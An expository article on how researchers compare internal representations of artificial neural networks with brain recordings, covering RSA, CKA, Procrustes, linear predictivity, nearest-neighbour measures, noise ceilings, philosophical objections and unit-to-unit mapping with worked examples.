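# Matching the relational geometry of neural representations in artificial networks and brains

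## What is compared when a network is compared with a brain

Researchers compare an artificial neural network with a brain by presenting both with the same stimuli, recording their internal responses, and calculating how similar those responses are. Neuroscientists do this to find out which networks are good models of brain systems such as the visual system. Machine-learning researchers use the same calculations to ask whether networks that started from different random settings, or learned from different data, end up organised alike. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, observe that researchers use claims based on these comparisons to decide which network designs are worth pursuing and which accounts of a mental function remain viable.

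Two systems can reach the same answer by different internal routes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns the activity in between. There are three broad ways to measure representational similarity, the subject here. One can pair individual elements of the network with individual elements of the brain, fit a mathematical map that predicts one system's activity from the other's, or, without matching elements, test whether both systems treat the same stimuli as similar and the same stimuli as different.

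### What gets recorded

An item is one stimulus (an image, word or sentence), and a unit is one measured element of a system. In an artificial network, the units are artificial neurons arranged in layers, and their numerical responses are called activations. The layers of an image network often produce a stack of two-dimensional maps, which researchers flatten into one long list. Language models produce a list for every word or word fragment, so researchers must choose how to get a single list for a whole sentence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which compares vision models with language models, averages the lists for all the fragments of a caption and reports that using only the last fragment gave no strong signal of similarity.

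The most detailed brain data come from electrodes that record the firing of single neurons, often in macaque monkeys. Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well networks account for neural and behavioural data, includes recordings from the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). These areas run roughly from early processing of edges to late processing of objects.

Much of the human data comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It measures these changes in voxels, which are small cubes of brain tissue. Each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons, so it is not equivalent to a recorded neuron or an artificial one. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large and widely used example, eight people each looked at roughly 10,000 photographs, most of them three times, in a scanner that resolved voxels 1.8 millimetres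 on a side. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* describes how a statistical model turns the slow blood signal into one response estimate per voxel for each viewing. Researchers then commonly average the estimates over repeated viewings of an image.

Most analyses examine one region of interest at a time. The region is a set of voxels or recording sites chosen by anatomy or function, and researchers treat the responses inside it as one system. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) also describes a "searchlight", which repeats the comparison for a small sphere of voxels centred on each voxel in turn to map where in the brain a model fits.

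Whatever the instrument, the representation is a table with one row per item and one column per unit. Let $X$ be the network's table, with $n$ items and $p$ units, and $Y$ the brain's, with the same $n$ items and $q$ units. The rows correspond, since row 12 of both tables belongs to the same photograph, but the columns have no such correspondence. Williams, Kunz and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* with two identical networks. If the neurons of one are renumbered, subtracting one table from the other gives a large difference, even though the networks are still the same in every respect that matters. A network and a brain are harder to match, because $p$ and $q$ usually differ and a given artificial neuron may have no counterpart in the brain at all. One can try to establish the pairing from data, but *Representational geometry* warns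 that this is difficult and generally takes a separate set of measurements.

### A rotation that changes every unit and no distance

Each row of the table is a list of numbers, so it can also be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. With two units, the point could be drawn on a sheet of paper; with 10,000 units, the space has 10,000 dimensions. The representation is then a cloud of $n$ points, one per item. Each column of the table gives a unit's tuning, which is how strongly each item drives that unit.

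Suppose a system with two units is shown a cup, a face and a house. Responses are measured relative to a resting level, so a negative number means activity below that level. Unit 1 responds only to the face and unit 2 only to the house. The two units' responses to an item form a point $(a, b)$, and rotating all three points by 45 degrees about the origin sends each $(a, b)$ to $\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\right)$.

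| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| House | 0 | 4 | −2.83 | 2.83 |

After the rotation, the face unit's activity goes up for faces and down for houses, while the house unit's activity goes up for both. A neuroscientist recording from either unit would describe it differently than before, but the distances between items are the same. The distance from cup to face is still $\sqrt{2.12^2 + 2.12^2} = 3$, and from cup to house it is still 4. The distance from face to house was $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ before the rotation and is now $\sqrt{4.95^2 + 0.71^2} = 5$.

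Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that the tuning of a set of neurons determines the distances between the items it represents, but many differently tuned sets can produce the same distances. A rotation, for example, turns each tuning curve into a weighted mixture of the old ones and leaves the distances unchanged. They also note that the distances do not show whether a few selective neurons carry the difference between faces and houses or whether it is spread thinly over the whole population. The distances do show how well a later stage could tell any two items apart, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the item.

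The relational geometry of a representation is the pattern of distances among items. Two systems can have the same geometry even if no unit in one is tuned like any unit in the other.

### The standard measures

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** starts by collecting the distances between all pairs of items into a square table, the dissimilarity matrix (RDM). It does this within each system separately, then correlates the two tables:

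$$D^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho\left(D^X_{i<j},\, D^Y_{i<j}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$, $i<j$ means that each pair counts once, and $\rho$ is usually Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank orders. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the three items above give 3 distances and a set of 92 images gives 4,186. Nili and colleagues prefer ranks because an fMRI signal may distort the underlying neural distances nonlinearly, and ranks stay the same under any distortion that preserves order. With Euclidean distances, the RSA score is therefore unaffected by rotation, reflection, shifts, overall scale, or any order-preserving stretch of the distances.

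That statement depends on the choice of distance. The original RSA work used a popular alternative, one minus the Pearson correlation between two items' response patterns. Computing this distance starts with subtracting each item's average over units, and a rotation changes that average. Klabunde and colleagues therefore list RSA's invariance to rotation as dependent on the distance. The Mahalanobis distance first rescales the space so that noise is equally strong in all directions, which is the condition Kriegeskorte and Wei needed.

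**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** replaces distances with inner products, which are large when two items' patterns point the same way. After subtracting each unit's mean over the items,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula appears to multiply units by units, and in a sense it does. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of items, of their inner product in $X$ times their inner product in $Y$. So it too compares relations among items. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, reflection, shifts and overall scale.

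RSA and CKA are closely related, although their literatures are separate. If $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of items $i$ and $j$, their squared distance is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, so a table of squared distances can be computed from a table of inner products. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams calls the two methods formally equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centring step. In practice they still differ, because standard CKA uses magnitudes while standard RSA uses ranks.

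**Procrustes alignment** rotates one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other and reports the remaining misfit:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F$$

The matrix $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection, so the comparison ignores both. Centring the columns also removes shifts. Williams and colleagues give another version that removes scale by first rescaling both clouds to the same overall size, then reports an angle. Both tables need the same number of columns, so researchers compress the wider one or pad the narrower one with zeros. The result is a true distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a brain region cannot be far from each other. RSA and CKA in their usual forms do not guarantee this.

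**Linear predictivity** drops the requirement of a rigid motion. For each brain unit $v$ the researcher finds a weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces its responses to some of the items, then tests the prediction on the others:

$$\hat w_v = \arg\min_w \lVert X_{\text{train}} w - y_{v,\text{train}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad s_v = \mathrm{corr}\left(X_{\text{test}} \hat w_v,\; y_{v,\text{test}}\right)$$

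The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* uses this method to predict single voxels in people listening to stories from the activations of the language model GPT-2. Because the blood signal lags behind the words, the regression includes the activations at six delays between 0 and 9 seconds. For monkey neurons, *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* uses a related regression with 25 components, tests it on ten successive held-out portions of the images, and takes the median over neurons.

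Without the penalty on large weights, rotating, stretching or shearing the predicting system, or applying any other invertible linear change, doesn't affect the fit, because different weights can undo the change. The penalty makes this somewhat less true, since a unit with tiny responses needs a large weight. The score also depends on which system predicts the other. A network may predict a brain region well while the region predicts the network badly, because the network contains much that the region lacks.

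**Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN)** asks only which items lie closest to which. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in $X$,

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)\right|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that every item has the same $k$ neighbours in both systems, and 0 means that no item has any neighbours in common. The measure ignores rotation, overall scale, the order of the neighbours within each set, and how the remaining items are arranged. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adopted it after CKA had shown only a weak trend of similarity between models, reasoning that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical. The paper used $k = 10$ among 1,024 pairs of images and captions. Both numbers affect how a score should be interpreted, because the score rises trivially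 towards 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes.

### Where the measures part company

The toy system shows how much the scores can differ. The first column of scores below compares the original cup, face and house responses with the rotated ones. The second compares the original with a version in which unit 1 responds twice as strongly, which moves the face to 6 and changes nothing else. The first row is a simple form of unit matching, which pairs the units one to one as well as possible and averages the correlations between paired units.

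| Measure | Rotated by 45° | Unit 1 doubled |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one unit pairing | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Procrustes angle (0° is perfect) | 0° | 17° |
| mKNN, $k = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Linear fit, same three items | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rotation affects the unit-pairing score, but doubling unit 1 does not. The scores of the measures that compare geometry change only with the doubling. RSA falls furthest because doubling unit 1 lengthens the distance from cup to face from 3 to 6, past the cup-to-house distance of 4, and with only three distances, one swap in the ranking lowers the score a lot. Neither change affects the linear fit.

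*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) ranks the fitted measures by how flexible a mapping they allow. Soft matching is the strictest, followed by Procrustes and then linear predictivity. Soft matching relaxes one-to-one pairing by letting a unit be partially matched to several others. RSA is not ranked because it doesn't fit a mapping.

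With two units and three items, the linear fit would have been perfect whatever the second system did, because any triangle can be stretched and sheared into any other. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to all representations with at least as many units as items and no redundancy among the items. This is a practical problem because network layers can have thousands of units, while experiments may use only hundreds of images. It is one reason why serious studies using linear predictivity test it on held-out items.

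Researchers disagree about whether a stretch should count as a difference. One argument against counting it is that the next layer of a network could absorb any invertible linear change by adjusting its own weights, without changing the output. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such changes do affect training, because networks learn fastest along the directions in which their inputs vary most. They add that networks with different random starting points develop similar large directions of variation, so the relative size of directions seems to be a regular product of learning. The first argument is more persuasive for researchers interested in what a later stage could extract, and the second for those interested in how the system has arranged its information.

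On real systems the measures agree more than the toy case suggests, but far from completely. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites results for a large collection of models in which penalised regression scores correlated at 0.73 with RSA scores and 0.67 with CKA scores, while RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.64 with each other. RSA and CKA therefore agreed no better with each other than either did with regression, even though their definitions are nearly the same. Choices such as whether to compare ranks or magnitudes evidently affect the scores.

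### When the matching items are unknown

Every formula so far requires row $i$ to correspond to the same item in both tables. The researcher supplies this pairing, which can be exact, as when a network and a monkey see the same image, or a judgement, as when a caption stands in for a photograph. The measure quantifies how well the two systems agree given that pairing.

Comparing two representations is harder when nobody has specified which points in one correspond to which points in the other. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, distinguish measuring how far two representations agree from bridging them, which means bringing both into a shared space. Measuring typically uses paired data, while bridging can be done with or without it. They trace the unpaired version in cognitive science to a 2002 method by Goldstone and Rogosky,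 which took two systems of concepts laid out in space and worked out the matches between individual concepts and the overall mapping at the same time. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, a more recent technique, looks for the pairing of points that makes the distances within one set agree best with the distances within the other.

Relational geometry makes such a search possible. If the cup, face and house had lost their labels, the side lengths 3, 4 and 5 would be enough to restore them, because only one assignment of labels to corners fits. If the triangle were equilateral, every assignment would fit equally well, and if it were nearly equilateral, noise in the distances could make a wrong assignment look right. Such a search is useful in practice when people have seen few of the same images. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that in the Natural Scenes Dataset, only 872 of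 the roughly 10,000 images per person were seen by all eight people, so a paired comparison across the whole group has to discard the rest.

### How high a score could go

Brain recordings are noisy. If the same person sees the same photograph twice, the voxels respond somewhat differently, and even a perfect model cannot predict the noise. The noise ceiling estimates the score that a perfect model would reach on a given dataset.

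For RSA, Nili and colleagues use the differences between people to estimate upper and lower bounds on the noise ceiling. They correlate each person's dissimilarity matrix with the group's average matrix, which gives an upper bound that is slightly too high because the average includes that person's own noise. They then leave the person out of the average and repeat the calculation to get a lower bound. For linear predictivity, a common method is to split the repeated trials in half and measure how well the halves agree. The monkey study described above divides the model's correlation by this reliability and squares the result. A raw correlation of 0.5 against a ceiling of 0.8 becomes $(0.5/0.8)^2 \approx 0.39$, or 39 per cent of the explainable variance.

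A model that scores well below the noise ceiling is missing something. If the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is low, better data are needed. The ceiling does not show whether the data measure the right thing. Khaous and Wisniewski, who work on speech, give the example of software that consistently mismeasures a vowel's resonances. Because the error repeats in both halves of the data, the ceiling stays high.

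A model that reaches the ceiling is also not necessarily the right one. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from a known geometry and scored several candidate models against it, including the true one. With Spearman's correlation, two cruder models that only sorted the images into categories scored significantly higher than the true model, and all three fell within the ceiling range. Kendall's $\tau_A$, a rank correlation that treats tied distances differently, put the true model first. With real brain data, the true model is unknown, so the ranking can't be checked this way.

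A spurious match is a high score or a convincing pairing that does not reflect the shared property it is taken to show. Chance can produce one, so a score needs a baseline from shuffled items. Spurious matches can also occur when almost any system would sort the stimuli the same way, or when two systems arrange the items alike but compute different things. Williams distinguishes two claims: good prediction means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while good geometric agreement means that the two organise it in the same way. Pairing units involves a third claim, that the two systems divide the work among their parts in the same way.

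## The case for comparing relations among items

Comparing geometries is convenient because it doesn't require matching individual artificial units to neurons. Many researchers who do it also think that a pattern of activity stands for a face because of where it lies among the patterns for other things, and that it matters little which neurons produce it. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit write that this geometry "defines the nature of the representation".

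### From squares to brain scans

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that whatever represents a square in the head need not be square, but should be more closely related to whatever represents a rectangle than to whatever represents a taste. They were responding to an old philosophical tradition which held that an internal representation resembles its object, so that the representation of a tomato is in some way round. Shepard and Chipman named their idea second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, and here the structure consists of relations, so that similar objects have similar representations.

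In 1998 Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on the idea that the visual system preserves relations among shapes, not the individual shapes. This would explain why people judge similarities among shapes fairly accurately but often misjudge the slant or curvature of a single surface. Edelman also distinguished degrees of fidelity. At a minimum, different objects must have different representations. If nearest neighbours stay nearest neighbours, the system can generalise from a known object to a similar new one. If the rank order of all the distances is preserved, then with enough items one can reconstruct the original arrangement, apart from its position, orientation and scale. Edelman and colleagues later looked for such a space in human visual cortex. According to *Examining Similarity Structure*, the arrangement of object categories derived from fMRI patterns was close to the one derived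 from people's similarity judgements.

The step to artificial networks came out of a dispute about meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept's content is its position in a network's space of activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this gives no way to say when two people share a concept. Their spaces would need the same dimensions, and deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing raises the original problem again. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match, or even be equal in number, as long as the distances among the points match. They computed the distances between all pairs of items in each network and correlated the two lists, a method now called RSA.

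As a test, they trained small networks to sort 627 light-spectrum readings into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and varied the number of units in the middle layer. Networks with one or two such units failed to learn the task. Among networks with three to ten, the distances between items in one network's middle layer correlated with those in another's at 0.934 on average, but with the distances between the raw inputs at only 0.232. The networks had therefore not simply copied a shared structure from the input.

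Laakso and Cottrell also gave networks different "sensory systems" by encoding the same readings in different ways. Among networks that received the readings as decimals, binary digits or smooth bumps of activity, distances correlated above 0.8, but the distances among those inputs already correlated at about 0.6 or higher. The fourth encoding just numbered the samples from 001 to 627, so it was almost unrelated to the others. Networks trained on it agreed less well with the rest, and in a second experiment the correlation was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which alone would push their items into the same five clusters. The experiment shows that geometry can be compared across networks of different sizes, but it is much less convincing as evidence that different senses lead to the same geometry.

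Kriegeskorte and colleagues brought the method to brain data in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They compared fMRI responses in early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, with computational models ranging from simple to complex. Kriegeskorte and Kievit use the term "representational dissimilarity trick" for the method's central step, which is to describe each system by a table of distances so that brains, models and behaviour are in the same format. By 2025, other papers had cited the 2008 article more than 3,300 times, according to *The topology of representational geometry*.

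### From arbitrary units to distances

The argument for comparing geometry assumes that individual units are arbitrary coordinates. For example, the distances between items agreed across two of Laakso and Cottrell's networks, even though one had three middle units and the other had ten, so their units could not all be matched. The assumption is nearly true by construction for voxels, because the tissue each voxel covers depends on where the person's head lies in the scanner. For neurons it is an empirical claim, and researchers who map individual units onto each other dispute it.

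Next comes a fact about readouts. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a population's activity, and neuroscientists often use it as a simple model of what a downstream neuron could compute. If the weights $w$ produce the output $Xw$, and a rotation $Q$ turns the representation into $XQ$, then the weights $Q^\top w$ produce the same output:

$$(XQ)(Q^\top w) = Xw, \qquad \lVert Q^\top w \rVert = \lVert w \rVert$$

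In the earlier example with a cup, a face and a house, a readout with weights $(1, 0)$ detected the face. After the 45-degree rotation, weights of $(0.71, 0.71)$ detect it equally well, giving 3 for the face and 0 for the house. The new weight vector has the same length as the old one, so the readout needs no stronger connections and picks up no more noise.

The third step is Kriegeskorte and Wei's point that distances determine how well a readout can tell items apart when noise is equally strong in every direction. If that noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and two items at distance $d$ are equally likely, the best linear readout mistakes one for the other with probability $\Phi(-d/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, it confuses cup and face (distance 3) 6.7 per cent of the time, cup and house (distance 4) 2.3 per cent, and face and house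 (distance 5) 0.6 per cent. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* states more generally that the full distance matrix captures the information available to any linear decoder. Kriegeskorte and Kievit add that geometry also shows the format of the information. Two categories may be separable in many arrangements, but if the members of each category cluster tightly, a later region can easily respond to them in the same way.

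If all this holds, relational geometry is a natural basis for comparing artificial networks and brains. It does not depend on how a system distributes a representation across its units, and it preserves the information that the next stage of processing could use.

The argument's weak point is its step from readouts to distances between items. The next layer can undo a stretch of the representation as easily as a rotation, so distances matter only if large weights carry a penalty or if they amplify some noise along with the signal.

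Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make this dependence exact. They take a target $z$, which is a list of the values a readout should produce for the $n$ items, and choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{b}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term is the cost of strong connections. The best weights are $w^* = X^\top z / (nb)$, so the readout's output is proportional to $K_X z$, where $K_X = XX^\top$ is the table of inner products between items after centring. The same calculation for the other system gives $K_Y z$. Multiplying the two outputs item by item and adding up gives $z^\top K_X K_Y z$, apart from a constant. Averaged over targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this becomes

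$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top K_X K_Y z\right] = \mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y) = \sum_{i,j} K^X_{ij} K^Y_{ij}$$

which is the numerator of linear CKA. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives CKA itself. A CKA score is therefore the average agreement between the best readouts of two systems over a very broad range of tasks.

If the penalty on weights is replaced with a penalty on the readout's activity, the same derivation gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores every invertible linear change and therefore most of the geometry. Choosing between CKA and CCA amounts to a claim about which resource is scarce in the brain. Average agreement across tasks can also mislead, because no brain region performs every possible task, and two systems that agree closely on average may still disagree on the one task that matters. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst cases.

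When weights are free, two networks can compute the same function with very different geometries. Suppose both have the same two units, which are equally variable and uncorrelated across the items. One network amplifies the first unit tenfold, the other amplifies the second, and the next layer in each divides by ten to compensate. The networks still compute the same function, but their linear CKA is 0.02 because a different unit dominates each table of inner products. *Contravariance Theory* proves that networks computing the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to zero, and shows that removing unequal scaling and redundant units before the comparison restores a perfect score in such cases. Trained networks probably differ less than free weights would allow, since Kornblith and colleagues observed that separately trained networks develop similar large directions of variation. That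 similarity is a finding about training and does not follow from the readout argument.

Harvey and colleagues also state a broader premise, that what one can decode from a region is a reasonable, though possibly imperfect, proxy for what the region does.

### Whether neighbours matter more than distances

The error rates above suggest that even exact distances may be more than one needs. Moving face and house from distance 5 to distance 10 would reduce a 0.6 per cent error rate to almost nothing, which is a small gain. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, argue on these grounds that the useful information may lie in a representation's topology, meaning which items are neighbours and how the whole set of points is connected. They suggest that variation among very large distances may be specific to one brain, and that variation among very small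 ones may be measurement noise. They compare a representational space to a storage room, where related things have to go together but unrelated things can go almost anywhere else.

To test this they flatten both ends of the range of distances. With a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$, each distance $d$ becomes

$$\mathrm{GT}_{l,u}(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d \le l \\ \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & l < d < u \\ 1 & d \ge u \end{cases}$$

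Setting the lower threshold $l$ to zero and the upper threshold $u$ to the maximum gives ordinary RSA. Bringing the two thresholds together leaves little more than a record of which items are neighbours.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether these tables could identify a brain region, using data from eight visual regions in 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They left out one person at a time, compared each of that person's regions with the average tables from the other people, and gave it the label of the closest match. The best thresholds were at 0.40 and 0.65 in the ranking of distances, so the method worked well without any gradation among the shortest 40 per cent of distances or the longest 35 per cent. But tables that emphasised topology did not differ significantly from tables that emphasised geometry in how well they identified regions ($P = 0.434$). Tables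 that recorded only the closest neighbours did worse than either.

Lin and Kriegeskorte repeated the test on ten copies of an image-recognition network trained from different random starting points, this time identifying layers. With little added noise, tables of geometry and topology again performed about equally. With more noise, geometry did better, even though robustness to noise had been part of the case for topology. They conclude that topology should not generally replace geometry, but they did show that much of a distance matrix is redundant for telling regions apart. Topology is still the right thing to test when a theory predicts only topology, for example that the neurons tracking an animal's heading form a ring.

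### A weak claim and a strong claim

In its weaker sense, the claim that two systems "share a geometry" means that the distances between items agree once a researcher has specified how the items in the two systems correspond. RSA, CKA and the other standard scores test this. So did Laakso and Cottrell, who labelled every point with the stimulus that produced it. The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable, also relies on photographs already paired with captions.

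The strong claim is that the geometry alone is enough to work out which items in two systems correspond. Goldstone and Rogosky tried this in 2002 with systems of concepts, and later researchers have tried it with human judgements and with brain data from subjects who saw different images.

The strong claim does not follow from the weak one, even when the weak one holds perfectly. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle have the same problem as the equilateral triangle described earlier. The circle can be rotated to any of twelve positions and also flipped over, so 24 ways of pairing the hues fit equally well. Human colour space isn't a perfect circle and may be irregular enough to avoid this. Paßler and Doerig (2024) point out in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* that blues can look darker than yellows, which makes the space asymmetrical.

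### Newman's objection

The relational view resembles structural realism in the philosophy of science and shares an old problem with it. Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, and *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) traces structural realism to this position. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that knowing only the structure would tell us almost nothing, because one can impose any structure on any set with enough members.

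The objection applies here too. Given a brain's distance matrix for 92 images, we can assign a pebble to each image and define the "distance" between two pebbles as the brain's distance between their images. The pebbles then have exactly the brain's geometry, with an RSA score of 1. So if we claim only that *some* relation among the pebbles has the same structure as the brain's, we are claiming only that there are 92 pebbles. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* raises a similar worry about neuroscientists who speak of the brain "mirroring" or "mapping" the world: someone patient enough can find a mapping between any two patterns.

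One reply to Newman's objection is that researchers are not free to invent the relation. They record activity, apply the same distance formula to both systems, and accept the result. The match with the pebbles disappears when the distances between them are measured with a ruler. Any of the thousands of distances among the 92 images could have differed between the two systems, so substantial agreement is a real discovery about them. This seems a good answer to the objection as Newman stated it, and it is why the weak claim is not trivial.

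Comparing measured distances still leaves researchers some freedom, because there are many reasonable distance formulas. *Geometry matters* (Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues, 2025) compared a face-recognition network with the judgements of 2,710 people, who picked the odd one out from sets of three faces in an online experiment. The network had been adjusted to predict their choices. For rotating three-dimensional heads, the correlation between people and network was 0.54 with Euclidean distance, 0.43 with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two patterns, and 0.33 with a distance that follows paths through neighbouring faces. All three are measured distances, so a researcher who tries several and reports the highest correlation regains a little of the freedom to pick the relation that Newman identified. The choice of distance therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on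 the result, such as discriminability under known noise.

The strong claim is more vulnerable to chance fits, because the search can choose whichever pairing of items best matches the distances. Three items in each system allow 6 pairings, and ten allow 3,628,800. A good fit is therefore weak evidence by itself. It becomes persuasive if the best pairing fits much better than the others, or if the researcher knows the true pairs, hides them from the search and checks the result against them.

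Measuring a relation also does not establish that the brain uses it. Paßler and Doerig, writing about the neural basis of conscious experience, borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam: an ant's trail in the sand may happen to look like Winston Churchill without depicting him. One could measure the resemblance, but nothing depends on it. They argue that a neural structure counts only if later processing exploits it, so that the relations among its states shape behaviour in a corresponding way. By this standard, the best-fitting structure in the brain may be the wrong one. The readout argument shows that a downstream region could use the distances, but establishing that it does requires evidence about behaviour or about the region's effects on other regions.

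Paßler and Doerig add that geometry does not determine what a representation is about. A ring of hues and a ring of compass headings could have identical distances between their items. They attribute the difference to the surrounding computation, so someone with only the two distance matrices could not tell which matrix described the hues.

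## The case for mapping units onto units

Comparing distances treats individual units as arbitrary coordinates. Two groups of researchers would rather map units onto units, but they disagree about how flexible the map should be. One group wants to predict the responses of every recorded neuron and allows any weighted sum of model units as the predictor, which makes the map more flexible than a rotation. The other thinks trained networks share the tuning of their individual units, so it allows little more than pairing one unit with another.

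### Predicting one neuron at a time

An encoding regression applies linear predictivity to each neuron or voxel in turn, and researchers have to choose how to fit, test and score it. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), an early example, used recordings from IT, a late visual area. The researchers fitted a penalised regression for each recording site on 80 per cent of the images, predicted the site's responses to the other 20 per cent, and repeated this for ten random splits. The model's score was the median share of explainable variance it captured across sites.

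They estimated the explainable variance from the agreement between halves of the repeated trials. Half the data is noisier than all of it, so they applied the Spearman-Brown correction, which turns a correlation of $r$ between halves into $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.75. They also predicted IT from recordings in V4, an earlier visual area, as a biological comparison for the networks' scores.

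Brain-Score works in much the same way. It averages each neuron's activity over a window from 70 to 170 milliseconds and takes the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019).

The researcher must also decide which model units may serve as predictors, and usually chooses all the units of a single layer. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that this choice implicitly assumes a one-to-one correspondence between layers and brain areas, although modern networks have far more layers than the visual pathway has areas.

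In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) assume that a good mechanistic model of the brain should predict firing rates, so they prefer maps to RSA, which only compares summary statistics. The reason to accept a flexible map is that brains differ. The estimated number of neurons in the human neocortex varies between people by up to a factor of two, and even the number of functionally identified areas can vary. One-to-one pairing would therefore fail between two healthy people, and it seems unreasonable to require a closer match from a network than from a second person.

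### Taking the map from other animals

This argument shows that some flexibility is necessary, and Thobani and colleagues propose a way to measure how much. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses in the same brain area between animals as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it, so one-to-one pairings are stricter than linear maps. A researcher then uses the same class to compare a network with a brain and test whether the network could pass for another member of the species. Since either of two animals can be mapped onto the other, the network has to be mapped onto the brain and the brain onto the network.

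Thobani and colleagues first tried this on simulated animals, which were copies of the image network AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Linear regression between the same layer of two copies did only moderately well in the middle layers. The cause was the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its summed input. At every layer, the copies were close to linearly related before that step, less so after it, and close to linearly related again at the next layer's inputs. They call this the zippering effect.

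A small example shows how this happens. The networks used the softplus function, $\sigma(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, which resembles the way a noisy neuron's firing rate rises with its input. Suppose a unit in one copy receives inputs of −2, 0 and 2 for three images, and a unit in the other copy receives exactly the opposite inputs. After softplus, the first unit's responses are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13, and the second's are 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13. No straight line predicts one set from the other, even though the inputs were perfectly related. The remedy is to undo the activation function, apply a linear map $W$, and then apply the function again:

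$$\hat y = \sigma\left(W\,\sigma^{-1}(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ contains the source animal's responses to one item and $\hat y$ contains the predicted responses of the other animal. The zippering map predicted held-out responses substantially better than linear regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do much better, which suggests that the map's predictions were already close to the best possible.

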